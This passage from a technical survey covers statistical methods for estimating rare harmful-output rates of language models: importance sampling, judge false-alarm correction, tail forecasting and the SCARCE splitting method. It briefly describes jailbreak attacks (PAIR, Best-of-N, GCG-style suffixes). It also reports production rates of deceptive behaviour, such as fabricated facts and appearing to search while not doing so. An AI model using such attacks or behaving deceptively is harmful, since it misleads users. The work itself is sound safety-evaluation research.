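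Substituting the cross-entropy choice into the variance formula gives

N × CV² = F/p − 1

where F is the share of traffic whose label has a non-zero failure rate. If the label fully determines failure, F equals p and the variance is zero, as for the ideal proposal q⋆. But if every label fails occasionally, F is 1 and the formula is exactly that of plain sampling. In that case the cross-entropy choice produces no reduction in variance at all, however strongly the failures are concentrated.

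Kim and colleagues describe the product of f and m as the variance-minimising proposal. Chen and Choe's result shows that this is correct only when all the non-zero values of m are equal, for example when every prompt either always fails or never fails. Majority votes over 16 answers bring many prompts close to that case, so the difference may matter little in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

Repeated runs of the same input change the optimum. With n runs in total to divide among the sampled inputs, the best proposal is proportional to

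f √(m(1 − m)/n + m²)

according to Cao and Choe (2018), in *Cross-Entropy Based Importance Sampling for Stochastic Simulation Models*. For a single run this reduces to f√m, and it approaches fm only when n is much larger than 1/m. They fit a mixture of Gaussians to this target by the cross-entropy method, so the method itself is compatible with random outcomes as long as the tester gives it the right target. Their main application is a wind turbine simulator that uses over 8 million random variables to generate the wind in each run. They bias only the simulator's input and leave those variables alone, much as a label proposal leaves the wording of the prompt to chance.

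### One prompt in a thousand

Suppose one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a risky slice of the traffic, and the model fails 1% of the time in that slice and never elsewhere. Then p is 10⁻⁵, and plain sampling needs about 10 million answers for a CV of 10%. Both formulas put every sample in the slice, where each has a weight of 0.001. N × CV² is then 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, so a CV of 10% needs only 9,900 answers.

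Now suppose every prompt outside the slice fails with probability one in a million. The total rate rises only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and 9% of failures come from outside the slice, but the two formulas no longer give the same result.

| Allocation | Share of samples in the slice | Samples for a CV of 10% | Typical estimate from 9,900 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.1% | 9.1 million | Zero, in 90% of runs |
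| Least variance | 9.1% | 1.0 million | 9% low, give or take 33% |
| Cross-entropy | 90.9% | 9.1 million | 9% low, give or take 10% |
| Slice only | 100% | Converges to a value 9% too low | 9% low, give or take 10% |

With 9,900 samples, the cross-entropy choice draws about 900 prompts from outside the slice, and these will almost certainly include no failures. The estimate then includes only the slice's contribution, which is 91% of the true rate. About one run in 1,100 does include an outside failure, which has a weight of 11 and makes the estimate roughly 100 times too high. Those rare runs keep the estimator unbiased and account for nearly all its variance. The true CV is about 300%, but the CV computed from a typical run is near 10%.

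For a developer who can tolerate an estimate 9% too low, the cross-entropy choice is therefore much better than its variance suggests. The sample size needed for a roughly correct estimate depends on the exponential of the KL divergence, which rises only from 4.6 to 5.4 when the diffuse failures are added.

But the developer does not know in advance that the missing part is 9%. With no failures among 900 outside prompts, the outside failure rate could be as high as 0.33%, which is 300 times the whole estimate. Showing that the rate is at most one in a million would take about 3 million outside prompts with no failures. Importance sampling over labels does not reduce that number, because it works by drawing fewer samples from traffic that seems safe.

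Diffuse failures take many samples to estimate, even with the least-variance allocation. That allocation puts 91% of its million samples outside the slice, where only about one failure is expected. That single failure contributes 10% of the estimate, so most of the error comes from whether a run finds none, one or two.

A defensive mixture helps only if its nominal share is large. Kim and colleagues use nominal shares from 10% to 50%. A proposal that puts the rest of its samples in the slice needs 8.3 million samples with a 10% share and 1.7 million with a 50% share. The best share in this example is about 91%.

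Their data also give some idea of how diffuse failures can be. In the three cases they highlight, a single slot value accounts for 81% to 86% of failures, leaving 14% to 19% outside it, compared with 9% in the example. On another template, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures were spread far more evenly. For every slot, moving at most 21% of the failures to other values would have made them uniform across that slot's values, so no single slot would make a very useful label.

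### Learning the failure rates

Since the developer knows the label shares, they can use stratified sampling instead of drawing labels at random. They fix the number of tests for each label and add up f(u) times its observed failure rate, which removes one source of noise. Under the classical rule, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to Jerzy Neyman's 1934 work, each stratum receives samples in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the outcome within it. For rare failures, this product is almost exactly f√m.

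Both versions require m(u) before the test that measures it has been run. Chen and Choe divide the budget into a pilot stage and a main stage and use the samples from both in the final estimate. If the failure rate follows a correctly specified formula with a few parameters, the best pilot size grows in proportion to n^(2/3), where n is the total budget. But when failures are rare, most labels will have none in the pilot. Treating their failure rates as zero would give those labels no further samples and remove them from the estimate.

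*TS-Neyman* draws plausible values for each stratum's variability from a Bayesian posterior, rather than relying on a single estimate, and allocates samples according to those values. A stratum therefore keeps receiving samples while its variability is uncertain. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) instead runs a smaller model ten times on every input and uses its uncertainty to form the strata and divide the budget. For rare harms, this would help only if the smaller model's uncertainty indicated which prompts the larger model fails on.

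Even perfect knowledge of m(u) has limited value if no label is very risky. The proposal's hit rate cannot exceed the highest m(u), so a CV of 10% takes at least about 100/max m(u) samples. If one in 10,000 prompts with the riskiest label fails, the minimum is about a million samples.

To go below that limit, a tester could also bias the answers by drawing them from a steered model. Each failure's weight would then be f(u)/q(u) times the weight of the answer. Chen and Choe's result covers this case too. The best q(u) is proportional to f(u) times the root mean square of the weighted verdict, which is the answer weight for a failure and zero otherwise. If steering reduced the mean square tenfold in every label, the example would need about 100,000 samples instead of a million. No one appears to have tested this combination, and it would have the same coverage problems as the steered proposals.

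### From the log to future traffic

All these estimates describe the traffic in the log. If the label shares change but the failure rate within each label does not, a developer can update the estimate without new tests by replacing f(u) with the new shares. In the example, if the slice grew from one prompt in 1,000 to one in 200, the overall rate would rise from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. People searching for weaknesses can change the shares much more. If they send only prompts from the slice, the failure rate is 1%, and the chance of at least one failure in 100 prompts is 63%.

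OpenAI has published failure rates from production traffic, which give some idea of how far off forecasts from old prompts can be. The table shows rates per 100,000 assistant turns for some of the categories in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The forecasts come from GPT-5.4's answers to conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment. The researchers finalized the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at its production results.

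| Category | GPT-5.2 in production | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

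An AI grader assigned the categories, and the sample leaves out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files. The rarest categories occur at close to the rate in the worked example. At a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, 700,000 conversations would contain about eight failures, and the estimate would have a CV of 36%. With the least-variance allocation, the same number of answers would give a CV of about 12%, provided the log contained enough different prompts from the slice.

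The largest forecast errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the production system, not from the change in traffic. To separate the two causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The differences between the systems accounted for most of the 21-fold error in the calculator category, and without them the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Even prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, gave an average error of 2.4-fold over three models, compared with 1.75-fold for recent OpenAI traffic.

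These results are for failures common enough to count and for successive models that people used in similar ways. The rate of a rare failure concentrated in one slice could shift much more, because it moves in proportion to the slice's traffic. For the median category, the rate also varied more from week to week within a single deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation.

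Later forecasts have been harder to check. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports that simulated and actual rates differed by a median factor of 1.5 when GPT-5.5 answered prompts from its own traffic. But OpenAI had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare its earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. For GPT-6 Astra, it reports about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as for its predecessor in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, but this result doesn't give a production rate.

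Reweighting the log cannot account for kinds of prompts that are missing from it. If a new model can operate a user's bank account, people will send it requests that they never sent to the old one. Those requests are not in the log, so the test will not include them, whatever q(u) the developer chooses.

### Forecasting beyond the tested prompts

Even when future prompts come from the same distribution, a large deployment will include some that are riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst of them will be. They convert each query's elicitation probability P, which is its query risk for a chosen behaviour, into a score

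ψ = −ln(−ln P)

Extreme value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave. For a broad class of distributions, it implies that the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is roughly linear in ψ when ψ is high. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest test scores and extend it.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities above 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above 10⁻⁴. Between these thresholds, −ln P falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. The line implies the same factor for each further tenfold step, so the riskiest 0.001% should have probabilities above about 1.7%. A developer could thus test 1,000 queries and predict that a deployment of 100,000 will include one that fails about one time in 60.

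They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using queries written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some misses must have been far larger. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

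Most of these tests scored a single harmful sentence, so they missed every other way of giving the same information. A smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled answers repeatedly and counted any that contained a key word. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They suggest building the test set from past traffic or a small beta test, but note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

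A small risky slice can make the extrapolation fail even without any shift. In the example with one risky prompt in 1,000, a random test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none from the slice. If it contains none and the other prompts all have a query risk near one in a million, the ten highest scores will be nearly equal, and the forecast for 100,000 prompts will also be near one in a million. But about 100 of those 100,000 prompts will come from the slice, where the average query risk is 1%.

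A developer could also use labels here by testing a few hundred prompts with each label, fitting a separate tail to each group, and adding up the tails, weighted by each label's share of traffic. The slice would then get its own forecast, but each line would be fit to only ten points, so the separate forecasts would be at least as noisy as the ones Jones and colleagues report.

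## What a fixed number of judge calls can establish

When no simple rule can detect a harm, a developer needs a judge's verdict on every sampled answer. An expert's verdict can cost far more than generating the answer, so the number of verdicts limits what a test can show. Suppose the developer can pay for 10,000 verdicts.

### When no answer fails

We assume for now that the judge never makes a mistake. If it finds no failures in 10,000 samples from the nominal distribution, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁴. If it finds none in 10,000 samples from a defensive mixture that takes half of its draws from the nominal distribution, the limit is looser, at 6 × 10⁻⁴.

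The difference comes from the importance weights. If no weight can exceed M, failures with a total nominal probability of p make up at least p/M of the proposal's samples. With 95% confidence, N samples without a failure therefore imply

p ≤ 3M/N

For the half-nominal mixture, M is 2. No proposal can have an M below 1, because making some outputs more probable makes others less probable. Plain sampling, where every weight is 1, therefore gives the lowest limit of this kind.

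The limit hardly improves even if the learned half of the mixture finds failures. Suppose it produces 2,000 harmful answers with tiny weights, the 5,000 nominal draws contain none, and the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The true rate could still be 5 × 10⁻⁴ if the model gives another kind of harmful answer with that probability and the learned half almost never produces it. The nominal draws would miss that kind 8% of the time, and the results would then look the same. A method that gave a limit below 5 × 10⁻⁴ for such results would be wrong too often for a 95% confidence limit.

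The same argument works for any rate up to 3 divided by the number of nominal draws. A method can report a slightly lower limit in some runs if it reports higher limits in others. For example, if it reports the lower limit in only half of the runs, that limit can be as low as 2.3 divided by the number of nominal draws.

A much lower limit requires an assumption about the failures that the test did not find. If the proposal were at least 100 times as likely as the original model to produce every harmful answer, each failure would have a weight of at most 0.01. Then 10,000 samples from the proposal without a failure would give a limit of 3 × 10⁻⁶. But samples from the original model can check this assumption only for failures common enough to appear among them.

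The limit is also much weaker for individual prompts. If the developer spreads 10,000 plain samples evenly over the 313 StrongREJECT requests, each request gets about 32. If there are no failures, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the average query risk but about 9% for any one request.

### Verdicts spent on choosing the proposal

Choosing a proposal also uses judge calls. In Liu and colleagues' test of the steered proposals, tuning used three quarters of the samples. Yang and colleagues' gradient search generates 38,400 answers, nearly four times the budget here, although they use a surrogate and so don't have to judge each one.

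The table shows the upper limit when none of the nominal draws fails, for several ways of dividing the budget.

| Verdicts for tuning | Verdicts for the estimate | Nominal draws in the estimate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 3,500 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 700 | 4.3 × 10⁻³ |

The standard cross-entropy algorithm draws its first tuning round from the nominal distribution, so the verdicts from that round can be included when calculating the limit. If the round has 1,000 samples, including them lowers the limit in the third row to 6.7 × 10⁻⁴.

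Tuning makes more sense when the aim is to estimate the rate. At a true rate of 10⁻⁵, 90% of runs with 10,000 plain samples contain no failures. To reach a CV of 10% with the 7,000 verdicts left after tuning, the proposal would have to be about 1,400 times as efficient as plain sampling. At the 10- to 20-fold efficiency that Angell and colleagues report, the CV would be between 85% and 120%. Drawing half of the samples from the nominal distribution at most roughly doubles the number needed for a given CV, which may be worth accepting to get a usable upper limit.

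### False alarms at a rate of one in 100,000

Real judges make mistakes, and when harmful outputs are rare, false alarms matter most. Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. Even if it catches every harmful output, about 99% of the outputs it flags are harmless. Among 10,000 plain samples, it would flag about ten, with about a 10% chance that at least one of them is harmful.

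A standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, subtracts the expected false alarms. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and let a be its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The share m of all outputs that it flags is then

m = sp + a(1 − p)

and solving for the failure rate gives

p = (m − a)/(s − a)

The tester estimates s and a from outputs that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

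Var(p̂) ≈ [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² a(1 − a)/n₀ + p² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − a)²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge has seen, n₀ the number of labelled harmless outputs and n₁ the number of labelled harmful ones. A 10% error at p = 10⁻⁵ means a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 10⁻¹². With a = 10⁻³ and s near 1, the middle term alone is about 10⁻³/n₀, so the tester needs about a billion labelled harmless outputs. More automated verdicts do not help, because they shrink only the first term, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also notes. Measuring sensitivity takes far fewer labels. At s = 0.9, about 100 labelled harmful outputs would keep its contribution to the error near 3%.

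It would be much easier to drop the judge and have people label random outputs. By the 100/p rule, 10 million labels would give the same precision. Lee and colleagues compare human labelling alone with a corrected judge, assuming automated verdicts are free and unlimited. Their condition implies that, for a rare failure, the corrected judge is better only if its false-alarm rate is below the failure rate.

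With few labels, the correction can produce impossible values. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checks whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For a film catalogue with only three labelled examples of nonexistent items, three of the four corrected rates were negative. In the example here, 10,000 labelled harmless outputs would contain about ten false alarms, give or take three. The resulting uncertainty in the false-alarm rate is alone about 32 times the true failure rate, so nearly half of the corrected estimates would be negative.

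The correction works better for common outcomes. Lee and colleagues tested it on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For six models, the corrected 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. In one test from *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), intervals that ignored judge error never contained the true value when the judge was strongly biased.

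### Combining cheap and expensive judges

The developer can have a better judge review every flag instead of subtracting false alarms. If a cheap judge with the same error rates screens 10 million outputs, it flags about 10,100, and reviewing those identifies the 100 real failures needed for a CV of 10%. *Who Drifted* (2026) lists prices of $0.000195 per verdict for a cheap model and $0.00156 for a strong one. At those prices, screening costs about $1,950 and review about $16, compared with $15,600 for using the strong model throughout. Generating the 10 million outputs would cost extra.

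Reviewing the outputs that the cheap judge flagged does not find the harmful ones it missed. Showing that the missed outputs add no more than 10⁻⁵ to the rate would require reviewing about 300,000 outputs it did not flag and finding none harmful.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein et al., 2025) works out how to divide a budget between the two judges. Its estimator starts from the cheap judge's verdict and adds a correction whenever the expensive judge also rates the output. The correction is weighted by 1/π, where π is the probability of that second rating. This is importance sampling applied to labels, and the estimator stays unbiased however inaccurate the cheap judge is.

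They tested it on the rate at which GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena comparisons. The cheap judge was a small fine-tuned model, and the expensive one was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash. When they set the policy using comparisons between other models, they reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the budget the expensive judge alone would need.

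That saving would not carry over to a rare harm if the expensive judge reviewed every output with the same probability. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, in that case, the cheap judge is worth using only if its mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the expensive judge's verdicts. That variance is about 0.25 for a win rate near one half, but only 10⁻⁵ in the rare-harm example. The cheap judge's error in that example is at least 10⁻³, so the best policy would not use the cheap judge.

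A policy does much better if it reviews doubtful outputs more often. Suppose the cheap judge catches 90% of failures and a human verdict costs as much as 1,000 cheap ones. By their formula, people should review every flagged output and about 1.5% of those the judge cleared. A CV of 10% then takes 76 million cheap verdicts and 1.2 million human ones, instead of 10 million human ones. But setting that fraction at 1.5% requires knowing that about one cleared output in a million is harmful, which is another rare-event rate to estimate.

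*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends this approach to several judges at once and relies more on the expensive ones as the budget grows.

### How the weights hide judge errors

Importance sampling makes real failures common in the sample, so the judge's false alarms can seem unimportant. Suppose we take 10,000 draws from the half-nominal mixture, with the same judge and a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Half of the 5,000 answers from the learned component are harmful, and the judge flags all of them. It also wrongly flags about five of the nominal draws and, at the same rate, two or three of the harmless answers from the learned component. More than 99% of the flags are then correct, and about three in four audits of 100 random flags would find no mistakes.

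However, almost all of the estimate comes from false alarms. The 2,500 harmful answers have an average weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁵, for a total of about 0.1. The five false alarms on ordinary answers each have a weight of nearly 2, for a total of about 10. Dividing the combined total by 10,000 gives an estimate near 10⁻³, about 100 times the true rate.

A proposal that doesn't mix in the nominal distribution would usually miss those false alarms and give an estimate near 10⁻⁵. This estimate is closer to the true rate, but only because the proposal doesn't cover some of the outputs the judge flags.

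The remedy is to check flags according to their weight. In this example, a person who reviewed the five or so heaviest flags would remove nearly all of the error. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at Pinterest for measuring how often users see content that breaks its rules. The system samples content in proportion to its views and a risk score, uses a language model to label it, and reweights the results. When an estimate jumps, experts review the flagged items that contribute most to it.

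Dobi and colleagues also warn against measuring error rates on a convenient set of labelled examples. Risky content may be harder to judge, so the error rates that affect the estimate are averages weighted by views. Dobi and colleagues measure them on a random subset of the same weighted sample, using the same weights. Lee and colleagues' correction works when the share of harmful outputs differs between the labelled set and the test, but only if the judge's error rates are the same in both. They could differ for a steered model if its harmless answers are harder to judge than ordinary harmless answers.

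At Pinterest, sampling by risk score found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. Sampling too aggressively can cancel the benefit. Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power in a simulation with violations near 0.5%. Violations then made up 20% of the sample, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times wider than with the original score because a few items with very large weights dominated each estimate.

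### Tuning a proposal on the judge's mistakes

If the judge's verdict defines failure, the cross-entropy method targets the nominal distribution conditioned on a flag. In the example, 99% of the outputs in that distribution are harmless, so a search that matched it exactly would produce false alarms 99% of the time.

The importance weights make it more likely that the judge's false alarms will dominate the fit, even when the search begins with a steered model that produces many harmful answers. A false alarm on an ordinary answer can have a weight near 1, so it counts about as much in the fit as 25,000 harmful answers with weights of 4 × 10⁻⁵.

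Selecting outputs by a judge's score also selects for the judge's errors, as research on jailbreaks shows. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 answers that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful during attacks on four models, and rated only 1,437 of them (22%) as harmful. Angell and colleagues use the same judge for harmful requests.

The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. A judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers would almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but it came last when each attack's rate was multiplied by the share of its flags that people confirmed.

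These figures do not measure the judge's false-alarm rate on ordinary answers, because the labelled set contains only answers that the judge had flagged. The attacks can also distort text in ways that normal conversations would not. Selecting only flagged answers is probably part of the reason four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset. Their poor results are still a reason for caution in any search that relies on thousands of automated verdicts.

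Adding more judges may not correct their errors. For some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. A developer who tunes the proposal on one model's verdicts and estimates with another's could therefore repeat the same mistakes in both stages. Having people check the flagged outputs with the largest weights before each fit would be safer, since those outputs influence the proposal most.

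### SCARCE: splitting along one direction in a judge's activations

A judge's internal activations can supply the graded score that its yes-or-no verdict lacks. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses these activations to run subset simulation, the splitting method that served as a check on the steel plate. The judge is Llama Guard 3, a Meta model trained to recognise unsafe text. It gives each answer a probability of being unsafe, and *SCARCE* counts the answer as a jailbreak if that probability is above 0.80.

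Averaging the activations in the judge's last layer over the answer gives 4,096 numbers, which a small network reduces to 64. The score is the answer's position along the direction in which those 64 numbers vary most.

Subset simulation raises the threshold on this score level by level, with about a tenth of the samples passing each time, until it reaches a fixed value τ. The result estimates the probability of a surrogate event A, that the score is at least τ. The event of interest, T, is that the judge finds a jailbreak.

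To correct for the difference between A and T, Wang and colleagues use labelled examples to measure precision, the share of outputs in A that are jailbreaks, and recall, the share of jailbreaks that fall in A:

P(T) = P(A) × precision/recall

If P(A) is 4 × 10⁻⁵, half of the outputs in A are jailbreaks (the precision), and A contains a quarter of all jailbreaks (the recall), then P(T) is 4 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 / 0.25 = 8 × 10⁻⁵. This calculation is exact when the precision and recall come from the distribution under test.

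The main experiment uses PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request to get past another model's refusals. PAIR succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B in 5% to 25% of conversations, depending on the turn. To make jailbreaks rare, Wang and colleagues assume that only a fraction η of users attack the model and that the others never cause a jailbreak. The reference rate is then η times the measured success rate. Over five turns and values of η from 0.001 to 0.1, the estimates differed from these reference rates by 2.6% on average.

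The references are much less precise than that. Their bootstrap intervals, from resampling the data, extend 27.9% to either side on average, so Wang and colleagues describe the result as agreement within the references' uncertainty. If these are 95% intervals, even a perfect estimate would typically differ from an independent reference by about 11%. The closer agreement suggests that the estimates and references share some errors. This would happen if the same labelled conversations were used for both the correction and the reference, because the precision and recall formula would then nearly reproduce the measured rate.

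The error depended heavily on the choice of direction. The line from the average harmless answer to the average jailbreak did almost as well, with an error of 2.8%. A logistic regression trained to recognise jailbreaks had an error of 115%, even though it separated the two groups better by a standard measure. The discrepancy arises because attacks are rare. At η = 0.001, there are about 1,000 ordinary users for every attacker, so the estimate doubles if ordinary users' answers reach τ even a thousandth as often as attackers' answers do.

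Wang and colleagues then tried the same direction and threshold on GCG-style attacks, which append optimised, often meaningless text to a request. The table compares estimates made with the correction from PAIR to estimates made with a correction refitted to the new attack.

| Attackers among users | Samples per level | Target rate | With the PAIR correction | With the refitted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
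| 1 in 1,000 | 20,000 | 7.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.38 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.82 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 7.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.18 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.11 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200,000 | 7.60 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.53 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.10 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the first row, the estimate with the PAIR correction is about 42% too low, and refitting reduces the error to 2.93%. The last row shows that a much larger sample does not remove the error caused by an outdated correction. The published confidence intervals would not reveal this error either, because they leave out uncertainty in precision and recall.

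Refitting also requires labelled examples of the new attack. The target in the table is η times the 7.6% of GCG-style examples that the judge labelled as jailbreaks. Someone with enough labels to refit the correction could calculate that percentage directly and multiply it by η, without any splitting. The method would be more useful if a correction fitted to one attack also worked for the next, but here it did not.

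These results don't show whether the judge is right. Llama Guard supplies both the activations and the labels, so the correction accounts for differences between the score and the judge's verdict, but not for the judge's mistakes about real harm. The reported errors would look the same if most of Llama Guard's flags were false alarms. The method also needs more than 10,000 verdicts, since even the smaller runs in the table use 20,000 samples per level.

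*SCARCE* includes a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only overestimates. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

estimate ≤ true probability/δ

At 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability. For the refitted estimate of 7.82 × 10⁻⁵, the true rate is therefore at least 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ at the same confidence. The bound holds at every level at once, so it remains valid if a tester stops early.

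The inequality makes the reported probability a lower bound on the true rate, not the valid upper bound that Wang and colleagues describe. An estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it. The proof also assumes that the fraction recorded at each level is not too high on average, which they support with experiments but do not prove for finite samples. The proof treats the correction factor as exact, so it would apply equally to the estimates that used the outdated PAIR correction.

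## Whether the subspace error bound holds for language models

For the steel plate, half the sum of the discarded eigenvalues of the matrix H is an upper bound on the KL divergence caused by keeping the nominal distribution in those directions. This bound does not apply to any of the language-model estimates, because its proof requires a continuous nominal distribution with light tails and a failure indicator whose logarithm has a gradient, and text meets neither condition. In theory, this could be fixed by using a prompt generator with continuous random inputs or a version of the bound for independent tokens. Either way, the bound would cover a proposal distribution only for an artificial distribution of prompts, not for real traffic.

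| Case | What is random | Is its density known? | Is there a graded, differentiable score? | How was the low-dimensional family chosen? | What checked the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel plate (Uribe and colleagues) | 869 Gaussian inputs | Yes | Yes, the stress | Leading eigenvectors of H | Subset simulation |
| Token tilt (Wu and Hilton) | Tokens of the prompt | Yes, the tokens are independent | A graded logit, with gradients only between tokens | Average gradient of the target's logit | 4.3 billion random prompts |
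| Activation splitting (Parulekar and Liu) | Last activations, through the prompt | No, it is fitted | Yes, the margin | None, all 512 coordinates vary | The same random prompts |
| Steered proposals (Angell and colleagues) | Answer to a fixed prompt | Yes | No, a judge's score with a cut-off | One direction from examples, three settings by cross-entropy | 10,000 plain samples per prompt |
| Retrained weights (Yang and colleagues) | Answer to a fixed prompt | Yes | Only a separate surrogate | None, a gradient search changes the weights | Mostly exact next-token probabilities |

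Only the plate example combines a known continuous density, a differentiable score and directions taken from H. No published study appears to report the eigenvalues of H for a language model.

### Why tokens and activations break the inequality

The proof starts from a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which uses the size of a function's slope to bound how uneven the function can be. Zahm and colleagues prove it for densities proportional to exp(−V − Ψ), where V curves upward at least as fast as some fixed quadratic and Ψ is bounded. If Ψ changes the density by a factor of at most κ, the error bound is multiplied by κ. A Gaussian qualifies with κ = 1, and some mixtures of Gaussians qualify with a larger κ.

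The inequality fails for text, whatever the value of κ. With a finite vocabulary and a fixed length there are only finitely many prompts, so their embeddings are isolated points, and so are the activations that a model computes from them. A smooth function can be flat around each of these points but have different values at different points. Its gradient is then zero everywhere that the distribution has any probability, so the right-hand side of the inequality is zero. The left-hand side is positive because the function's value varies between points.

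A tester could blur each point into a small Gaussian to get a proper density, but the constant in the inequality then grows very quickly with the distance between points. For two equally likely points separated by eight standard deviations of the blur, the constant is more than 1,000, compared with 17 for a single Gaussian with the same overall variance. At 12 standard deviations, it exceeds 10 million. With a constant of 1,000, a tolerance of 0.01 would require the discarded eigenvalues to sum to less than 0.00002.

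Heavy tails are a separate obstacle, because a distribution that satisfies the inequality must have tails that fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The Student-t distribution that Parulekar and Liu fitted to activations has much heavier tails, so it does not satisfy the inequality for any constant, even though it is smooth and continuous.

### What happens as the smoothing vanishes

The bound applies to the smoothed event but not to the real one, because H usually grows without limit as the smoothing parameter s shrinks.

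For small s, only inputs within a distance of about s from the failure boundary contribute much to H. The squared gradient there is of order 1/s², and the share of failures that close to the boundary is of order s, so the product is of order 1/s. To get the exact limit, write t = g/s and integrate across the boundary. The smoothing curve contributes

∫ [1 + tanh t]² × ½[1 − tanh t] dt = 1

so for any unit direction u,

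s × uᵀHu → (1/p) ∫ (u·∇g)²/‖∇g‖ f(x) dS, integrated over the boundary g = 0

The right-hand side is zero only if u is tangent to the boundary at every point. If the boundary tilts or bends even slightly along a discarded direction, the slope in that direction grows like 1/s.

For a flat boundary four standard deviations from the origin, with the single retained direction off by one degree, the bound is about 0.008 for s = 0.1, 0.066 for s = 0.01 and 0.64 for s = 0.001. The true divergence for the unsmoothed event is about 0.07. At s = 0.1 the bound is therefore within the usual tolerance of 0.01, although the true divergence is seven times that tolerance. At s = 0.001 the bound is more than nine times the true divergence. Neither error matters much here, because a divergence of 0.07 hardly changes the number of samples needed, but a tester who reports "certified to 0.01" is making a claim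 about the smoothed event, not the unsmoothed one.

In *Sharp detection of low-dimensional structure in probability measures*, Li and colleagues use a stronger inequality that takes the dimension into account. Applied to k discarded coordinates z, it gives

KL ≤ ½ E‖z‖² − k/2 + ½ ln det E[(∇_z ln Iₛ − z)(∇_z ln Iₛ − z)ᵀ]

where the averages are over the smoothed failure distribution. The logarithm slows the growth from 1/s to ½ ln(1/s) for each affected direction. With the one-degree error and s = 0.0001, the original bound is 6.4 and this one is 1.3. It still grows without limit. Li and colleagues also have no formula for the directions that minimise it, although in their experiments gradient descent reached the same minimum from every starting point.

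A yes-or-no judge is worse, because there is no g to smooth. The verdict is constant on either side of the boundary, so its gradient is zero wherever it exists. Computing H from such verdicts would give a matrix of zeros, which would wrongly imply that no direction matters. A five-grade judge, like the one Angell and colleagues use, has the same problem, except that its verdict has four jumps instead of one.

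Yang and colleagues guide their search with a differentiable surrogate, but its gradient is with respect to the proposal's weights. The tester chooses those weights, and they have no nominal distribution, so H is undefined for them.

### Failures that nobody has found

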